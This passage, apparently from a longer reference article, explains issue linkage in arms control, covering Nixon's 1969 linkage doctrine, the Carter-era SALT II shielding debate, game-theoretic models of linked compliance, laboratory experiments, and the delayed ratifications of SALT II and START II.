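# Linking arms control compliance to unrelated disputes and sanctions

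## What linkage means and where it enters an arms control agreement

In arms control agreements, states agree to limit, reduce or ban weapons, usually with rivals they do not trust. Those rivals also quarrel over wars, borders, trade and the treatment of dissidents. Linkage means making conduct on one issue depend on conduct on another that the parties could settle separately. In arms control, a government using linkage refuses to negotiate, ratify, carry out or remain in an agreement unless the other side changes its behaviour elsewhere. Governments often combine linkage with sanctions, which are economic, financial or travel restrictions that states impose to punish or change conduct.

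The term "linkage" entered American policy towards the Soviet Union in 1969. Linkage has since complicated nuclear agreements with Russia and Iran and the disarmament of Iraq. It could also complicate any agreement on advanced artificial intelligence between states that compete as broadly as the United States and China do. It is still disputed whether linkage causes agreements to break down or merely accompanies breakdowns that have other causes.

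### What an arms control agreement contains

The core of an arms control agreement is a set of limits. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded SALT I, named for the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It included the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side two sites for missiles that shoot down incoming missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. It also included a five-year interim agreement that capped long-range offensive missiles at roughly the numbers each side had built or begun to build. *The Trend toward Soviet-American Détente*, a chapter of the book *Three and a Half Powers*, gives the figures as 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine-launched missiles for the United States, and 1,618 and 740 for the Soviet Union. President Carter, in a speech held by the American Presidency Project, called these caps the first agreed limits on the number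 of offensive weapons.

Limits mean little unless the parties can verify that others keep them, through inspections, data exchanges and technical monitoring. For about two decades after 1945, American negotiators wanted inspectors on Soviet soil and Soviet leaders refused. Reconnaissance satellites made that dispute less important and SALT possible, but they work poorly against a party that hides things. The proposals Carter described in 1977, in remarks also kept by the American Presidency Project, included an end to concealment and a shared database in which each government would declare its current weapons.

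Monitoring produces ambiguous evidence, so an agreement also needs a forum for compliance disputes, which are disagreements about whether a party has broken its obligations. The ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission for this purpose, and delegates from the two governments met there in private. The treaty also had an exit clause, which let either side leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests.

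### Tactical linkage, substantive linkage and spillover

*The Politics of Linkage* (Stein, 1980) defines linkage as a state making its actions on one issue depend on another state's behaviour in a different issue area. This definition covers cases with very different logic.

Tactical linkage joins issues that have no necessary connection, for bargaining advantage. Nixon's administration obtained limits on Japanese textile exports by tying them to the return of Okinawa, the Japanese prefecture that American forces had occupied since 1945. The same administration declined to use its security leverage in this way against textile exporters in Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, so the link to Okinawa was a choice.

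Substantive linkage joins issues that are already connected. A working missile defence makes the other side's offensive missiles less useful and gives it a reason to build more, so a cap on offensive missiles is hard to sustain if defences are unlimited. Soviet negotiators insisted on including antiballistic missiles in SALT I, and the US and Soviet governments signed the agreements on offensive missiles and on defences on the same day. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist quoted in Leebron's *Linkages* (2002), distinguished linkers who construct a connection between issues from those who point to one that already exists.

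Spillover is damage that one dispute does to cooperation on another issue without anyone choosing it as a tactic. Strategic arms talks might have opened in 1968, but the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia that August, and the resulting atmosphere ruled them out for the year. This happened even though President Johnson's administration had wanted to keep arms talks separate from other conflicts.

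Linkage can work through promises or threats. In October 1969 Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that if Moscow helped bring an acceptable peace in Vietnam, the United States might do something dramatic to improve relations. In the spring of 1972, after North Vietnam launched an offensive with largely Soviet supplies, Nixon and Kissinger decided to threaten to cancel the coming Moscow summit. Oye distinguishes exchange from extortion. Linkage is extortion when the party insisting on it would gain from agreement on the first issue whatever the other side did about the second. By that test, a president who holds back a missile treaty he thinks is good for his own country is practising extortion, and giving up a benefit to do it. Leebron cautions that the line between the two depends on the status quo and on what the parties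 want. Making a treaty conditional looks like withholding it if both governments already expect it, and like offering a reward if neither does.

A government that announces its condition beforehand gives the other side a chance to change course, while retaliation afterwards can only punish or warn about next time. Without an announcement, the other side may never have known that the two matters were connected.

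### The doctrine of 1969

On 4 February 1969, two weeks after taking office, Nixon sent the same letter to his secretaries of defense and state. The State Department's Office of the Historian published it in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. Nixon wrote that the Johnson administration had looked for agreements wherever it saw a mutual interest and had tried to insulate them from conflicts elsewhere. He thought this might be sound for cultural or scientific exchanges. But on the crucial issues, he believed Soviet leaders would use arms talks as a "safety valve" for intransigence elsewhere, and he pointed out that disarmament talks had followed the 1956 invasion of Hungary within nine months.

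He then applied the idea to SALT, saying that the decision on when to start talks should take account of progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations on Vietnam, even if that meant waiting longer than the technical review required. He also said the United States should, at least in public, keep open the option of holding no talks.

Kissinger explained the reasoning to reporters two days later. He said the common view in the 1950s was that political settlements had to come before arms settlements, and that some arms control specialists had reacted by treating the arms race as a largely separate problem. Ten years of negotiation had brought some successes, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet both arms and tension had grown. He could name many incidents from the previous twenty years that had political causes, but found it hard to name one caused by the balance of arms. Arms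 control separated from politics, he reasoned, might therefore make political conflict safer to wage. In his memoirs, excerpted in Time as *The Detente Dilemma*, he added that after each aggressive Soviet move, people would argue that the new tension made arms talks even more important. He did not oppose SALT, and he disagreed with conservatives who rejected any agreement that Soviet leaders would sign.

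It is hard to say how strict Nixon meant the link to be. His letter disclaimed "artificial linkages" between specific elements of different issues. On 19 February he told congressional leaders that the press had misunderstood him, and that progress on political problems was not "a condition" of progress on arms. Nine days later he repeated this to President de Gaulle of France, but said he opposed an arms agreement without political progress because it would create a false euphoria. He seems to have wanted parallel movement on both, with Washington judging how much was enough. This gave him flexibility but left Soviet leaders without a fixed standard to meet.

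Results were mixed. SALT began in November 1969, while the Vietnam War was still going on. When Kissinger went to Moscow in April 1972, Soviet leaders refused to stop arming Hanoi, though they made a concession on arms by agreeing to count submarine-launched missiles. Nixon mined Haiphong harbour on 8 May, but the summit still took place two weeks later. *The Trend toward Soviet-American Détente* finds signs that Soviet arms shipments to North Vietnam fell after mid-1972, perhaps under a tacit understanding, but attributes Soviet reasonableness at the summit mainly to fear of an American alignment with China and secondarily to a weak economy. The Office of the Historian's summary of *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969-1976, Volume I* is more favourable to linkage. It credits linkage, realism and triangular diplomacy (using relations with one country as leverage over another) with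 helping to produce SALT, an opening to China and détente (the relaxation of Cold War tension). Because so many pressures were acting at once, the 1972 agreements are weak evidence that linkage worked.

### The case for shielding

By 1978 the two governments were negotiating a second treaty, SALT II, and the Soviet Union was intervening on Ethiopia's side in its war with Somalia. Officials in Carter's administration disagreed openly about whether the intervention should affect the negotiations. Those who wanted to keep the two separate were arguing for shielding, or compartmentalisation, in which the parties keep an agreement going despite disputes elsewhere.

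Paul Warnke, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued against linkage on the grounds that an agreement should be judged by whether it advances American security on its own merits. The United States only hurts itself by giving up an agreement that does so over Soviet misconduct elsewhere, he reasoned, and no amount of Soviet good behaviour makes any other agreement worth signing. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that there was no linkage between SALT and Ethiopia.

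The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a lobbying organisation of scientists and engineers, reprinted both statements that April with an essay, *Linking SALT to Ethiopia or Unlinking It from Detente?* The FAS council doubted that the threat was credible, since everyone knew that the United States wanted SALT too. It also recalled that Kissinger had tried and failed in 1976 to trade progress on arms control for the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, replied that Angola was not his country, and Kissinger later told reporters that he had held no bargaining cards.

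Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, described linkage as spillover. He said the administration was not imposing it, but Soviet exploitation of local conflicts might, by complicating the talks and any later ratification. FAS answered that such forecasts are self-fulfilling, because a president who predicts that he will lose Senate votes over Ethiopia gives senators a reason to vote against ratification. Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet commentator on American affairs, similarly objected that a government's own conduct helps shape the political atmosphere it complains about. Both objections had merit. A sincere prediction of spillover and a threat presented as a prediction can use the same words, and outsiders can seldom tell which they are hearing.

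But Warnke's dilemma assumes that officials can judge an agreement's merits without considering the other side's general behavior, which Nixon and Kissinger had denied. Carter came close to their view. In instructions to Vance dated 14 April 1978, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he wrote that SALT served both countries, but he worried that Soviet leaders would present it as proof of good relations while pursuing political aims elsewhere by military means.

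The Carter administration had made it harder to shield SALT II from unrelated disputes. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* quotes Carter saying in January 1979 that the agreement would lay a basis for increased friendship, and Harold Brown, his defense secretary, calling SALT the foundation of an enduring political relationship. A treaty promoted this way looks like a failure if relations don't improve. FAS had foreseen this problem and proposed separating SALT from détente, so that the Senate could ratify a useful treaty calmly, without summits or talk of a new era.

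### Who decides what is unrelated

In 1977 Carter wrote to Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident. American officials said human rights and SALT were entirely separate. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, replied that détente depended on respect for each country's sovereignty, laws and customs. A year later the two sides had switched positions. Americans now connected SALT to Ethiopia, and Arbatov dismissed the connection. Brezhnev complained of attempts to link the agreement with "other political problems" to pressure his country.

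FAS concluded cynically that a state denies linkage when its position is strong and invokes it when it has no other answer. That fits these two episodes, but it was a polemical claim, and there are less cynical explanations. Leebron cites the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye for the view that what counts as an issue is subjective. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, argued that governments redefine issues as their knowledge and objectives change. States can disagree about what belongs to an issue even when they are discussing only weapons. In SALT I, Soviet negotiators wanted to count as strategic any weapon that could reach the other party's territory, which would have included many American forces based overseas and excluded the Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. American negotiators refused, although the Soviet side saw those overseas forces as part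 of the problem the talks were meant to solve.

Two governments can disagree in good faith about whether an issue is separate from an agreement or a precondition for it. A workable test is whether the parties could settle one matter and leave the other open. By that test, missile defence was related to missile ceilings, but the dispute over Ethiopia was not, however strongly Americans felt about it.

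### Four points of entry

An outside dispute can become linked to an agreement before it takes effect, either during talks or at ratification. The American constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so 34 senators can block one, and they may do so for any reason. In 1978 FAS observed that conservatives often cared less about a treaty's details than about how the United States would treat the Soviet Union afterwards. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Senate never voted on SALT II.

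Once an agreement is in force, sanctions can obstruct inspections even if they weren't aimed at arms control, because inspectors need visas, flights and ways to pay their bills. Russia cited travel restrictions resulting from sanctions as a reason when it halted American inspections in August 2022 under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

Some agreements trade restraint on weapons for sanctions relief, which is difficult because states often sanction the same country for several reasons. A government may lift every sanction tied to a nuclear programme but keep those tied to terrorism or human rights, and banks may still avoid the country as a result. The state that gave up part of its programme then concludes that it has been cheated, even though the other side can show that it lifted every sanction it agreed to lift.

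Linkage can enter at exit because a state that wants to leave usually judges for itself whether its reasons are good enough, so it can act on an unrelated grievance. It can withdraw after the notice period, or it can suspend the agreement, which means it stops performing while claiming to remain a party. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Either way, the state usually loses access to inspections and data on the other side's weapons when bad relations give it the most reason to want them.

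## How tying issues together changes the incentive to comply

Fearon's *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* models cooperation in two phases. States first bargain over which of many possible treaties to adopt, and then each is repeatedly tempted to cheat on it. Linking issues can help in both phases, for different reasons. In the second phase, it helps only under fairly narrow conditions, and outside them it can destroy cooperation that would have survived if governments had kept the issues separate.

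### Linkage as a trade

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, thought that most well-publicised linkage proposals came from states trying to extend their power in one area into others. But they also saw a reason for linkage in the economics of exchange, because linking issues can leave both sides better off.

Suppose a cap on missiles would leave state A better off by 5 and state B worse off by 2, while a tariff cut would leave B better off by 5 and A worse off by 2. (All the payoffs and accident rates for states in this section are invented.) If the proposals come up separately, B refuses the cap and A refuses the tariff cut, but each state gains 3 by accepting both together. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, notes the same possibility in crises, where adding an issue can create an agreement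 that both sides prefer to conflict.

The negotiation scholar James Sebenius developed a similar argument in 1983. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage*, a later paper on environmental treaties, names him, Tollison and Willett as pioneers of the idea and notes that they also stressed its transaction costs. Negotiating a package requires more experts and ministries than negotiating a single issue, and it gives more people something to object to.

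If Haas was right that governments redefine issues as their knowledge changes, negotiators who link two issues for convenience may come to see them as one problem. If they don't, the deal lasts only as long as each side still values what it gets from it.

Proposing a trade can weaken the side that proposes it, as the political scientist James Morrow pointed out in 1992. When A offers a tariff cut in return for the missile cap, B has to ask why A didn't simply insist on the cap, since a government ready to hold out or risk a confrontation would have less need to offer anything in return. So B concludes that A is less resolute than it seemed, and demands more. A can foresee this and may never make the offer, even though the trade would have benefited both.

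The problem is probably smaller where packages are routine or a third party proposes them, because the offer then reveals less about who needed it. Trager also observes that states often admit to less resolve on one issue than on another. This weakens their bargaining position on the first issue but may make their firmness on the second easier to believe.

### The condition for compliance

Linkage, as *The Politics of Linkage* defines it, covers both the terms of a deal and what states do long after they have signed it. Most of the theory about linkage after signing began with companies. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) asked when firms that meet in several markets find it easier to keep prices high together. Like states under a treaty, colluding firms have no court to enforce their bargain, so each has to find it worth keeping.

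Theorists usually represent this situation as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both cheat. When the rounds continue, a player who cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Three quantities decide whether that prospect is enough:

- g is the one-time gain from cheating while the other side complies.
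- v is the value, in each period, of continued cooperation compared with a breakdown.
- δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a government puts on the next period relative to the present one.

Suppose that cheating ends cooperation for good. The cheater then loses v in the next period, which is worth δv today, then a further δ²v, then δ³v, and so on. The losses add up to δv/(1 − δ). A government therefore complies if

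g ≤ δv/(1 − δ).

The same condition can be written as a minimum weight on the future, δ ≥ g/(g + v). A low δ may reflect impatience or doubt that the relationship will last. A leader who expects to lose office soon, or expects a war next year, has less to lose from cheating now.

### Borrowing deterrence from another issue

Suppose two governments have an arms agreement and a trade agreement, and each government values a benefit next year at 0.8 times the same benefit this year (δ = 0.8). The future cooperation they could lose is then worth δ/(1 − δ) = 4 times its yearly value.

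| | Gain from cheating (g) | Yearly value (v) | Future loss (4v) | Does each side comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms alone | 10 | 2 | 8 | No |
| Trade alone | 4 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Both, linked | 14 | 5 | 20 | Yes |

On its own, the arms agreement fails because a government gains 10 by cheating and loses only 8 when the agreement ends. The trade agreement holds because cheating on it gains 4 and loses 12. If each government threatens to end both agreements after a violation of either, a cheater will lose both whichever one it breaks, so it does better to break both than to break one. It would then gain 14 but lose 20, so both agreements hold.

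The trade agreement had 8 units of deterrence more than it needed, and the arms agreement was 2 short. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, calls such a surplus "slack enforcing power". In his basic model, linkage moves the surplus to where there is a shortage but doesn't increase the total, so two agreements that both fall short will still do so when linked. This is also why Bernheim and Whinston found that linking identical markets makes no difference if firms can observe everything.

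Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, illustrates the effect with two markets. To keep prices up, firms must place a weight on the future of at least 0.5 in one market and 0.707 in the other. If they link the markets, a weight of 0.618 is enough for both. McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, had already shown formally that linking several Prisoner's Dilemmas could let players cooperate where it would otherwise be irrational.

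Linkage helps, however, only when the weight governments place on the future falls within a limited range. In the arms and trade example, the minimum weight needed for compliance is about 0.83 for arms alone, 0.57 for trade alone and 0.74 for the two together. Above 0.83, the arms agreement holds without linkage. Between 0.74 and 0.83, it holds only if linked to trade. Between 0.57 and 0.74, linkage makes the trade agreement fail when it would have held alone. At a weight of 0.7, for example, trade alone would hold because the future loss from cheating is 7 and the gain is 4. If the governments link the two, the future loss is about 11.7 and the gain from cheating on both is 14, so each government breaks both agreements. Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Multigame contact and cooperation*, derive this result and suggest that a casual reader of the earlier literature might miss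 it.

The effect of linkage changes if the issues affect each other. Spagnolo finds that linkage adds to total deterrence when issues are substitutes, meaning that cheating on both together brings less than the sum of the separate gains. When they are complements, cheating on both brings more than that sum. A state that breaks a test ban and a missile cap together might get new warheads and the missiles to carry them, which could be worth more than either violation alone. Linkage can still help in such cases, but Spagnolo shows that if it would prevent governments from delegating the two issues to independent agencies that won't cheat at the same time, they may do better to delegate than to link.

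### Sanctions already in force

Now suppose that B invades a neighbour and A responds by ending trade. The missile limits are unchanged, and A may never have meant to connect them to the war. But both governments have lost the 3 units a year from trade that made restraint worthwhile, and only the arms condition is left. Cheating on arms still brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 8, so in this symmetrical example both A and B have reason to cheat.

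Sanctions already in force cannot deter a later violation, because the target government has lost the trade they block whether or not it cheats. A government that imposes its strongest sanctions over one dispute therefore has fewer threats left for another.

Partial sanctions leave some deterrence in place. If A only reduces trade, and the yearly value of trade and the gain from cheating on it shrink in proportion, the linked agreements in the example hold as long as at least a quarter of the original trade remains. At exactly a quarter, the gain and the loss from cheating on both agreements are each 11. So a sanctioning state that also wants to preserve an arms agreement has reason to leave some trade that it could still cut off.

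A could also offer to restore trade if B complies on arms, so that B's compliance would again determine whether it gets the lost 3 units a year. But B has to believe that A will lift the sanctions while the war continues. If A imposed them because of the war, and its legislature expects them to last as long as the war does, B has little reason to believe an offer of relief for keeping to the missile limits.

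### Accidents

Under a real agreement, monitoring equipment gives false alarms, officials misread ambiguous clauses, and crises end cooperation that both sides valued. The simplest models leave out these problems, because in them each side sees at once whether the other has complied, and cooperation ends only if someone cheats.

Thomas shows how imperfect monitoring can affect linked issues. In his example, firms cannot tell whether a fall in sales comes from weak demand or from a rival's secret price cut, so they abandon collusion after any fall. Each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a fall. If the firms treat the markets separately, collusion survives in both with probability 9/16, in one with probability 6/16 and in neither with probability 1/16. If a fall in either market ends collusion in both, the probability that it survives in both is still 9/16, but the probability that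 it survives in neither rises to 7/16, because linkage also ends collusion in the market where it would otherwise have survived.

For example, cooperation on arms might break down by mishap in 2% of years and cooperation on trade in 10%. If the agreements are separate, the chance that arms cooperation lasts ten years is 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 82%. If a breakdown in either ends both, and the mishaps are independent, the chance of lasting one year is 0.98 × 0.90, or 88.2%, and the chance of lasting ten years is about 28%. Almost all of the difference comes from trade disputes unrelated to weapons.

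The 82% applies to an arms agreement that could survive on its own. The one in the table could not, so 28% would be better than nothing if the linked deal held. At this accident rate it does not hold, because a government has less reason to protect cooperation that it expects to lose anyway. Each government in the linked agreement gives next year a weight of 0.8, and cooperation has an 88.2% chance of lasting until then. The product is an effective weight of about 0.71, which reduces the future loss from cheating from 20 to about 12. That is less than the 14 gained by cheating, so the linked deal fails as well. It would need a combined accident rate below about 8% a year to work.

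The two issues may also differ in how visible cheating is. Customs data show quickly whether trade has stopped, while evidence about hidden missiles is often ambiguous. A government might reserve its harshest punishment for when it sees signs of cheating on both issues, to avoid overreacting to a false alarm. Thomas finds that this adds no incentive to comply if cheating on one issue is perfectly visible. Nobody cheats where others will certainly see it, so signs of cheating never appear on both issues and the harsh punishment never follows. In the arms example, a state could violate the missile limits and avoid that punishment by continuing to trade normally. The other government could instead cut off trade whenever the evidence pointed to a missile violation, but it would then also do so after false alarms.

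Governments can shorten punishments or investigate before they punish, so that fewer accidents lead to permanent breakdowns. Both approaches also give cheaters less to fear.

### Linked games in the laboratory

Some experimental evidence supports the lesson that linkage turns partial cooperation into all or nothing. Montez and colleagues had 436 students in Lausanne play two Prisoner's Dilemmas side by side, for money. Cheating on a cooperating partner gained a player 81 points in the hard game and 9 in the easy game. In both games, continued cooperation was worth 75 points a round more than mutual cheating. Some students played both games with the same partner, and others had a different partner in each. After the first three rounds, each match had a fixed 10%, 50% or 90% chance of continuing to another round.

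The theory predicts that linkage should matter at 50%, because students with one partner should be able to cooperate in both games and those with two partners only in the easy one. But having a single partner didn't raise average cooperation at any of the three probabilities. At 50%, when students had cooperated in both games and seen cheating in just one, they responded by cheating in both about 25% of the time with one partner and about 15% with two. Complete cooperation and complete breakdown were both more common with one partner, and their effects on average cooperation roughly cancelled out.

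In a second experiment, 128 students saw the result of the hard game before they played the easy one. In theory, this should make linkage much more effective, because punishment can begin immediately. The students again linked the games, but overall cooperation still didn't rise.

A later study was less favourable to linkage. In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025) simulated players who gradually learn better strategies. The simulations predicted more cooperation from two games with the same partner than from one game at a time. The successful strategies cooperated fully only with a partner who had just cooperated in both games. But in the experiment that followed, with 316 students in the United Kingdom, those who played two games at once cooperated less than those who played one, even when they had the same partner in both.

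Students playing for small sums are a poor stand-in for governments, which have advisers and time to deliberate, and can explain themselves. Still, pooled deterrence failed to raise cooperation even in games with clear rules and no doubt about who had cheated, two advantages that diplomats lack.

### Domestic politics and disputed facts

The models treat each state as a single player that adds up gains and losses. In practice, the exporters who would lose from a trade cut and the military officials who want a banned weapon are different groups, and a government may care more about one than the other. Trade losses deter a violation only to the extent that the exporters can influence the decision.

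Linkage can change who takes part in the domestic politics of an agreement. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, argues that wider negotiations helped to overcome domestic resistance to freer farm trade by broadening what was at stake, and that international institutions made the linkage more credible. An arms agreement tied to trade could win business support in the same way, but it could also draw opposition from people who dislike the trade terms.

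*Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) adds domestic bargains to the repeated game. In Lohmann's model, a broken promise at home can trigger a breakdown in cooperation abroad, or vice versa, so a government with more credibility than it needs in one arena can use the surplus in the other. She also identifies conditions under which governments do better to keep domestic and international issues separate.

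Disputed facts are harder for the theory to handle. Even in Thomas's model, where the firms don't know what caused a bad result, both know that it occurred. Governments often disagree about whether there was a violation, or about who committed the first one. A threat to end all cooperation after a breach is then dangerous, because each side may sincerely believe that it is punishing the other. Linkage also gives governments a motive to find violations. A government that wants to leave a costly trade agreement can look for a breach of the arms limits and present its exit as a response.

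The victim must also still be able to punish the cheater afterward. A firm that undercuts its rival for a month makes some money, and the rival can cut its own prices the next month. But a state that secretly builds a decisive weapon may leave the other side too weak or too frightened to retaliate. The gain from cheating then lasts, and the future losses may never come. Even if the victim can retaliate, ending trade hurts it too, and both governments would gain by resuming trade once the cheating is over. A state that expects the victim to give in for this reason will discount the threat from the start.

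## Ratification and talks held up by other quarrels

A threat to end an agreement deters cheating only if both sides already benefit from it. They benefit much less from a treaty awaiting ratification, so a legislature can hold it up in protest over another quarrel without an immediate loss. Talks are even easier to stop, because a government only has to decline the next meeting. It is also hard to tell whether the quarrel stopped the agreement or only gave opponents a better reason to do what they already wanted.

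### SALT II before the Senate

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Some of the negotiations took place during a war over the Ogaden, a mostly Somali region of Ethiopia that Somalia invaded in July 1977. That winter the Soviet Union flew in arms for Ethiopia and Cuba sent more than 10,000 troops. Brzezinski later said that SALT lay buried in the sands of the Ogaden, but the negotiators kept meeting throughout the war. If the war hurt the treaty, it did so through spillover, by making senators and voters less willing to trust the Soviet Union.

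Soviet leaders used linkage too. In December 1978, with most of the treaty text settled, Carter announced that the United States would recognise the People's Republic of China. The historian Matthew Oyos writes that Soviet leaders then postponed the signing summit, hoping to discourage closer ties between Washington and Beijing. He estimates that this delayed the treaty by three or four months. Otherwise, the Senate might have received it in early spring, when polls still showed strong support.

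In late August 1979 Frank Church, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, announced that American intelligence had found a Soviet combat brigade of 2,000 to 3,000 men in Cuba. Church supported SALT II but faced a difficult re-election campaign in Idaho. He postponed his committee's work on the treaty and said the Senate would not approve it while the brigade remained. Soviet officials replied that the unit had been in Cuba since 1962 and was there for training, and American officials found that such a force probably had been there for years. Carter, who had called the situation unacceptable, settled on 1 October for Soviet assurances and closer surveillance. The brigade stayed, and on 9 November the committee approved the treaty by nine votes to six.

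Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, to delay the floor debate on SALT II. Carter maintained that the treaty still served American security and did not withdraw it, although Oyos writes that he did. The Senate never returned to the treaty.

### How much support was left by December 1979

Public support for the treaty had been falling for months before the invasion of Afghanistan, though this sequence makes the invasion look decisive. *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (Platt, 1982) collects the polls. NBC News and the Associated Press found 72% in favour and 19% against in April 1979, 50% to 40% in July, and 43% to 50% in September. Most of the fall came before Church's announcement. Among respondents it considered informed, Gallup found three supporters for every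 opponent in March 1979 but an even split in both September 1979 and March 1980, so the invasion seems to have moved opinion very little.

Americans still supported arms control in general. Harris polls from 1977 to 1979 found between 67% and 80% in favour of a SALT agreement in the abstract. But over the same period, more Americans came to want military superiority over the Soviet Union, which a treaty with equal ceilings could not provide.

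Platt blamed the Carter administration's political management. Around the turn of 1978, officials chose to present SALT II as a modest improvement and a step towards a more meaningful SALT III. In Platt's view, this drew attention to the treaty's shortcomings and lent credibility to its critics, while senators who wanted deeper cuts, such as George McGovern and William Proxmire, lost enthusiasm. He thought the administration should have stressed the treaty's importance from the start, as Nixon's had with SALT I. FAS had given nearly the opposite advice in 1978, when it urged Carter to separate the treaty from hopes for détente. The two recommendations are compatible if a president can describe a treaty as vital for preventing nuclear war without promising that it will improve Soviet behaviour. Carter's officials tended to play down the treaty itself while raising hopes that it would improve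 Soviet behaviour.

Platt's explanation depends on a counterfactual, and polls are an imperfect guide to how senators would have voted. On 20 December, days before the invasion, the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a report that found the treaty, as it stood, contrary to American security interests. Ten members voted for the report and seven abstained. Oyos judges that ratification had become too close to call by the time of the invasion, but this may overstate the treaty's chances, since ratification required two-thirds of the Senate.

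Some of the linkage in the Senate served domestic political ends rather than putting pressure on Moscow. Skinner (1994), in *Executive and Congressional Use of Security Linkage During the Late 1970s*, challenges the usual assumption that American officials invoked linkage mainly to influence Soviet conduct abroad, arguing that it was as much about the domestic politics of national defence. She also finds that members of Congress tended to link issues more tightly than executive officials did. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whose opinion on defence carried weight with other senators, made it known that his support depended on larger military budgets. Only Carter, not the Soviet Union, could act on that condition, and in December he proposed a substantial increase. Politics in Idaho also influenced Church's handling of the brigade at least as much as events in Cuba did.

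The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the Senate debate on SALT II, but it is doubtful that the treaty would otherwise have won the 67 votes it needed. The invasion also gave Carter a way to avoid a vote he might have lost.

The two governments largely kept the limits anyway. Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, yet his administration adhered to its terms until 1986, after the treaty would have expired. Each side knew that if it broke the ceilings, the other could build more. But this restraint was weaker than a treaty in force. The Soviet Union never reduced its launchers and bombers from about 2,500 to the 2,250 that SALT II required. When Reagan's officials accused it of concealing missile test data and testing a prohibited new missile, they were invoking a political commitment that was not legally binding on either side. Withholding ratification did little to punish the Soviet Union,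 and the United States lost a reduction in Soviet forces.

### SALT I during the bombing of Vietnam

In April 1972, American aircraft bombing the Haiphong area hit Soviet merchant ships in the harbour. After Nixon mined the harbour in May and extended the bombing of North Vietnam, some Soviet leaders wanted to call off the Moscow summit. Brezhnev went ahead with it, and he and Nixon signed the SALT I agreements on 26 May while the bombing continued.

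The two governments wanted the agreements badly enough to shield them from the war. It also helped that the Soviet government, the aggrieved party, did not have to persuade an independent legislature. Brezhnev needed the agreement of a small group of colleagues, and that month he removed one prominent opponent, the Ukrainian party leader Petro Shelest, from his post. Carter, by contrast, had to win the votes of 67 senators, many of whom faced re-election. The ABM Treaty also needed the Senate's approval, but no outside grievance stood in the way in 1972, and the Senate approved it that August by 88 votes to 2.

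The comparison therefore does not prove that Nixon and Brezhnev were better than Carter at keeping issues apart. The Senate probably would not have approved a treaty with the Soviet Union by that margin if the Soviets had been bombing an American ally and hitting American ships in the spring of 1972.

### START II in the Duma

Russia gained an independent legislature after the Soviet collapse, and that legislature soon held up a treaty too. START II, which George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The US Senate approved it by 87 votes to 4 in January 1996, but it stalled in the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament.

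Many of the deputies' objections concerned the treaty itself. Land-based multiple-warhead missiles were the core of Russia's force, and without them Russia could reach the permitted total only by building hundreds of single-warhead missiles it could not afford. In 1997 the two governments agreed to extend the deadline for reductions from 2003 to 2007. Deputies also worried about American missile defences and NATO's plan to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic.

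By late 1998 the prospects for ratification had improved. Russia's older missiles were wearing out, and without a treaty the United States could keep a much larger force than Russia could pay for. The Duma was preparing to take up ratification in December when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days because it had obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors. Deputies postponed the vote. Yevgeny Primakov, the prime minister, revived the effort, and the Duma planned to vote in early April 1999. On 24 March NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of Albanians in Kosovo, and the deputies postponed the vote again.

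The evidence that outside disputes caused delay is stronger here than for SALT II, because each postponement closely followed an attack and came when a vote was near. Neither attack changed the warhead limits or the burden they would place on Russia. Deputies were protesting American use of force without Security Council authorisation, and ratification was one of the few things Washington wanted from them.

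The Duma finally approved the treaty on 14 April 2000, by 288 votes to 131. Russian anger over Kosovo persisted, but the December 1999 elections had weakened the Communists and their allies, and Vladimir Putin, the new president, wanted the treaty. Much of the delay had therefore depended on the Duma's membership.

Even then START II never took effect. The Duma had required that the United States first approve the 1997 extension and related agreements that distinguished permitted from restricted missile defences under the ABM Treaty. Many Republican senators disliked the ABM Treaty, and Clinton never submitted those agreements to the Senate. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

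Disputes over Iraq and Kosovo delayed the treaty by about sixteen months, but it failed because of a dispute over missile defence. That linkage was substantive, based on the same connection between offence and defence that had shaped SALT I. If the Duma had ratified the treaty in December 1998, it would probably have attached a similar condition, and the treaty would probably have failed for the same reason.

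### The CFE Treaty and the Istanbul commitments

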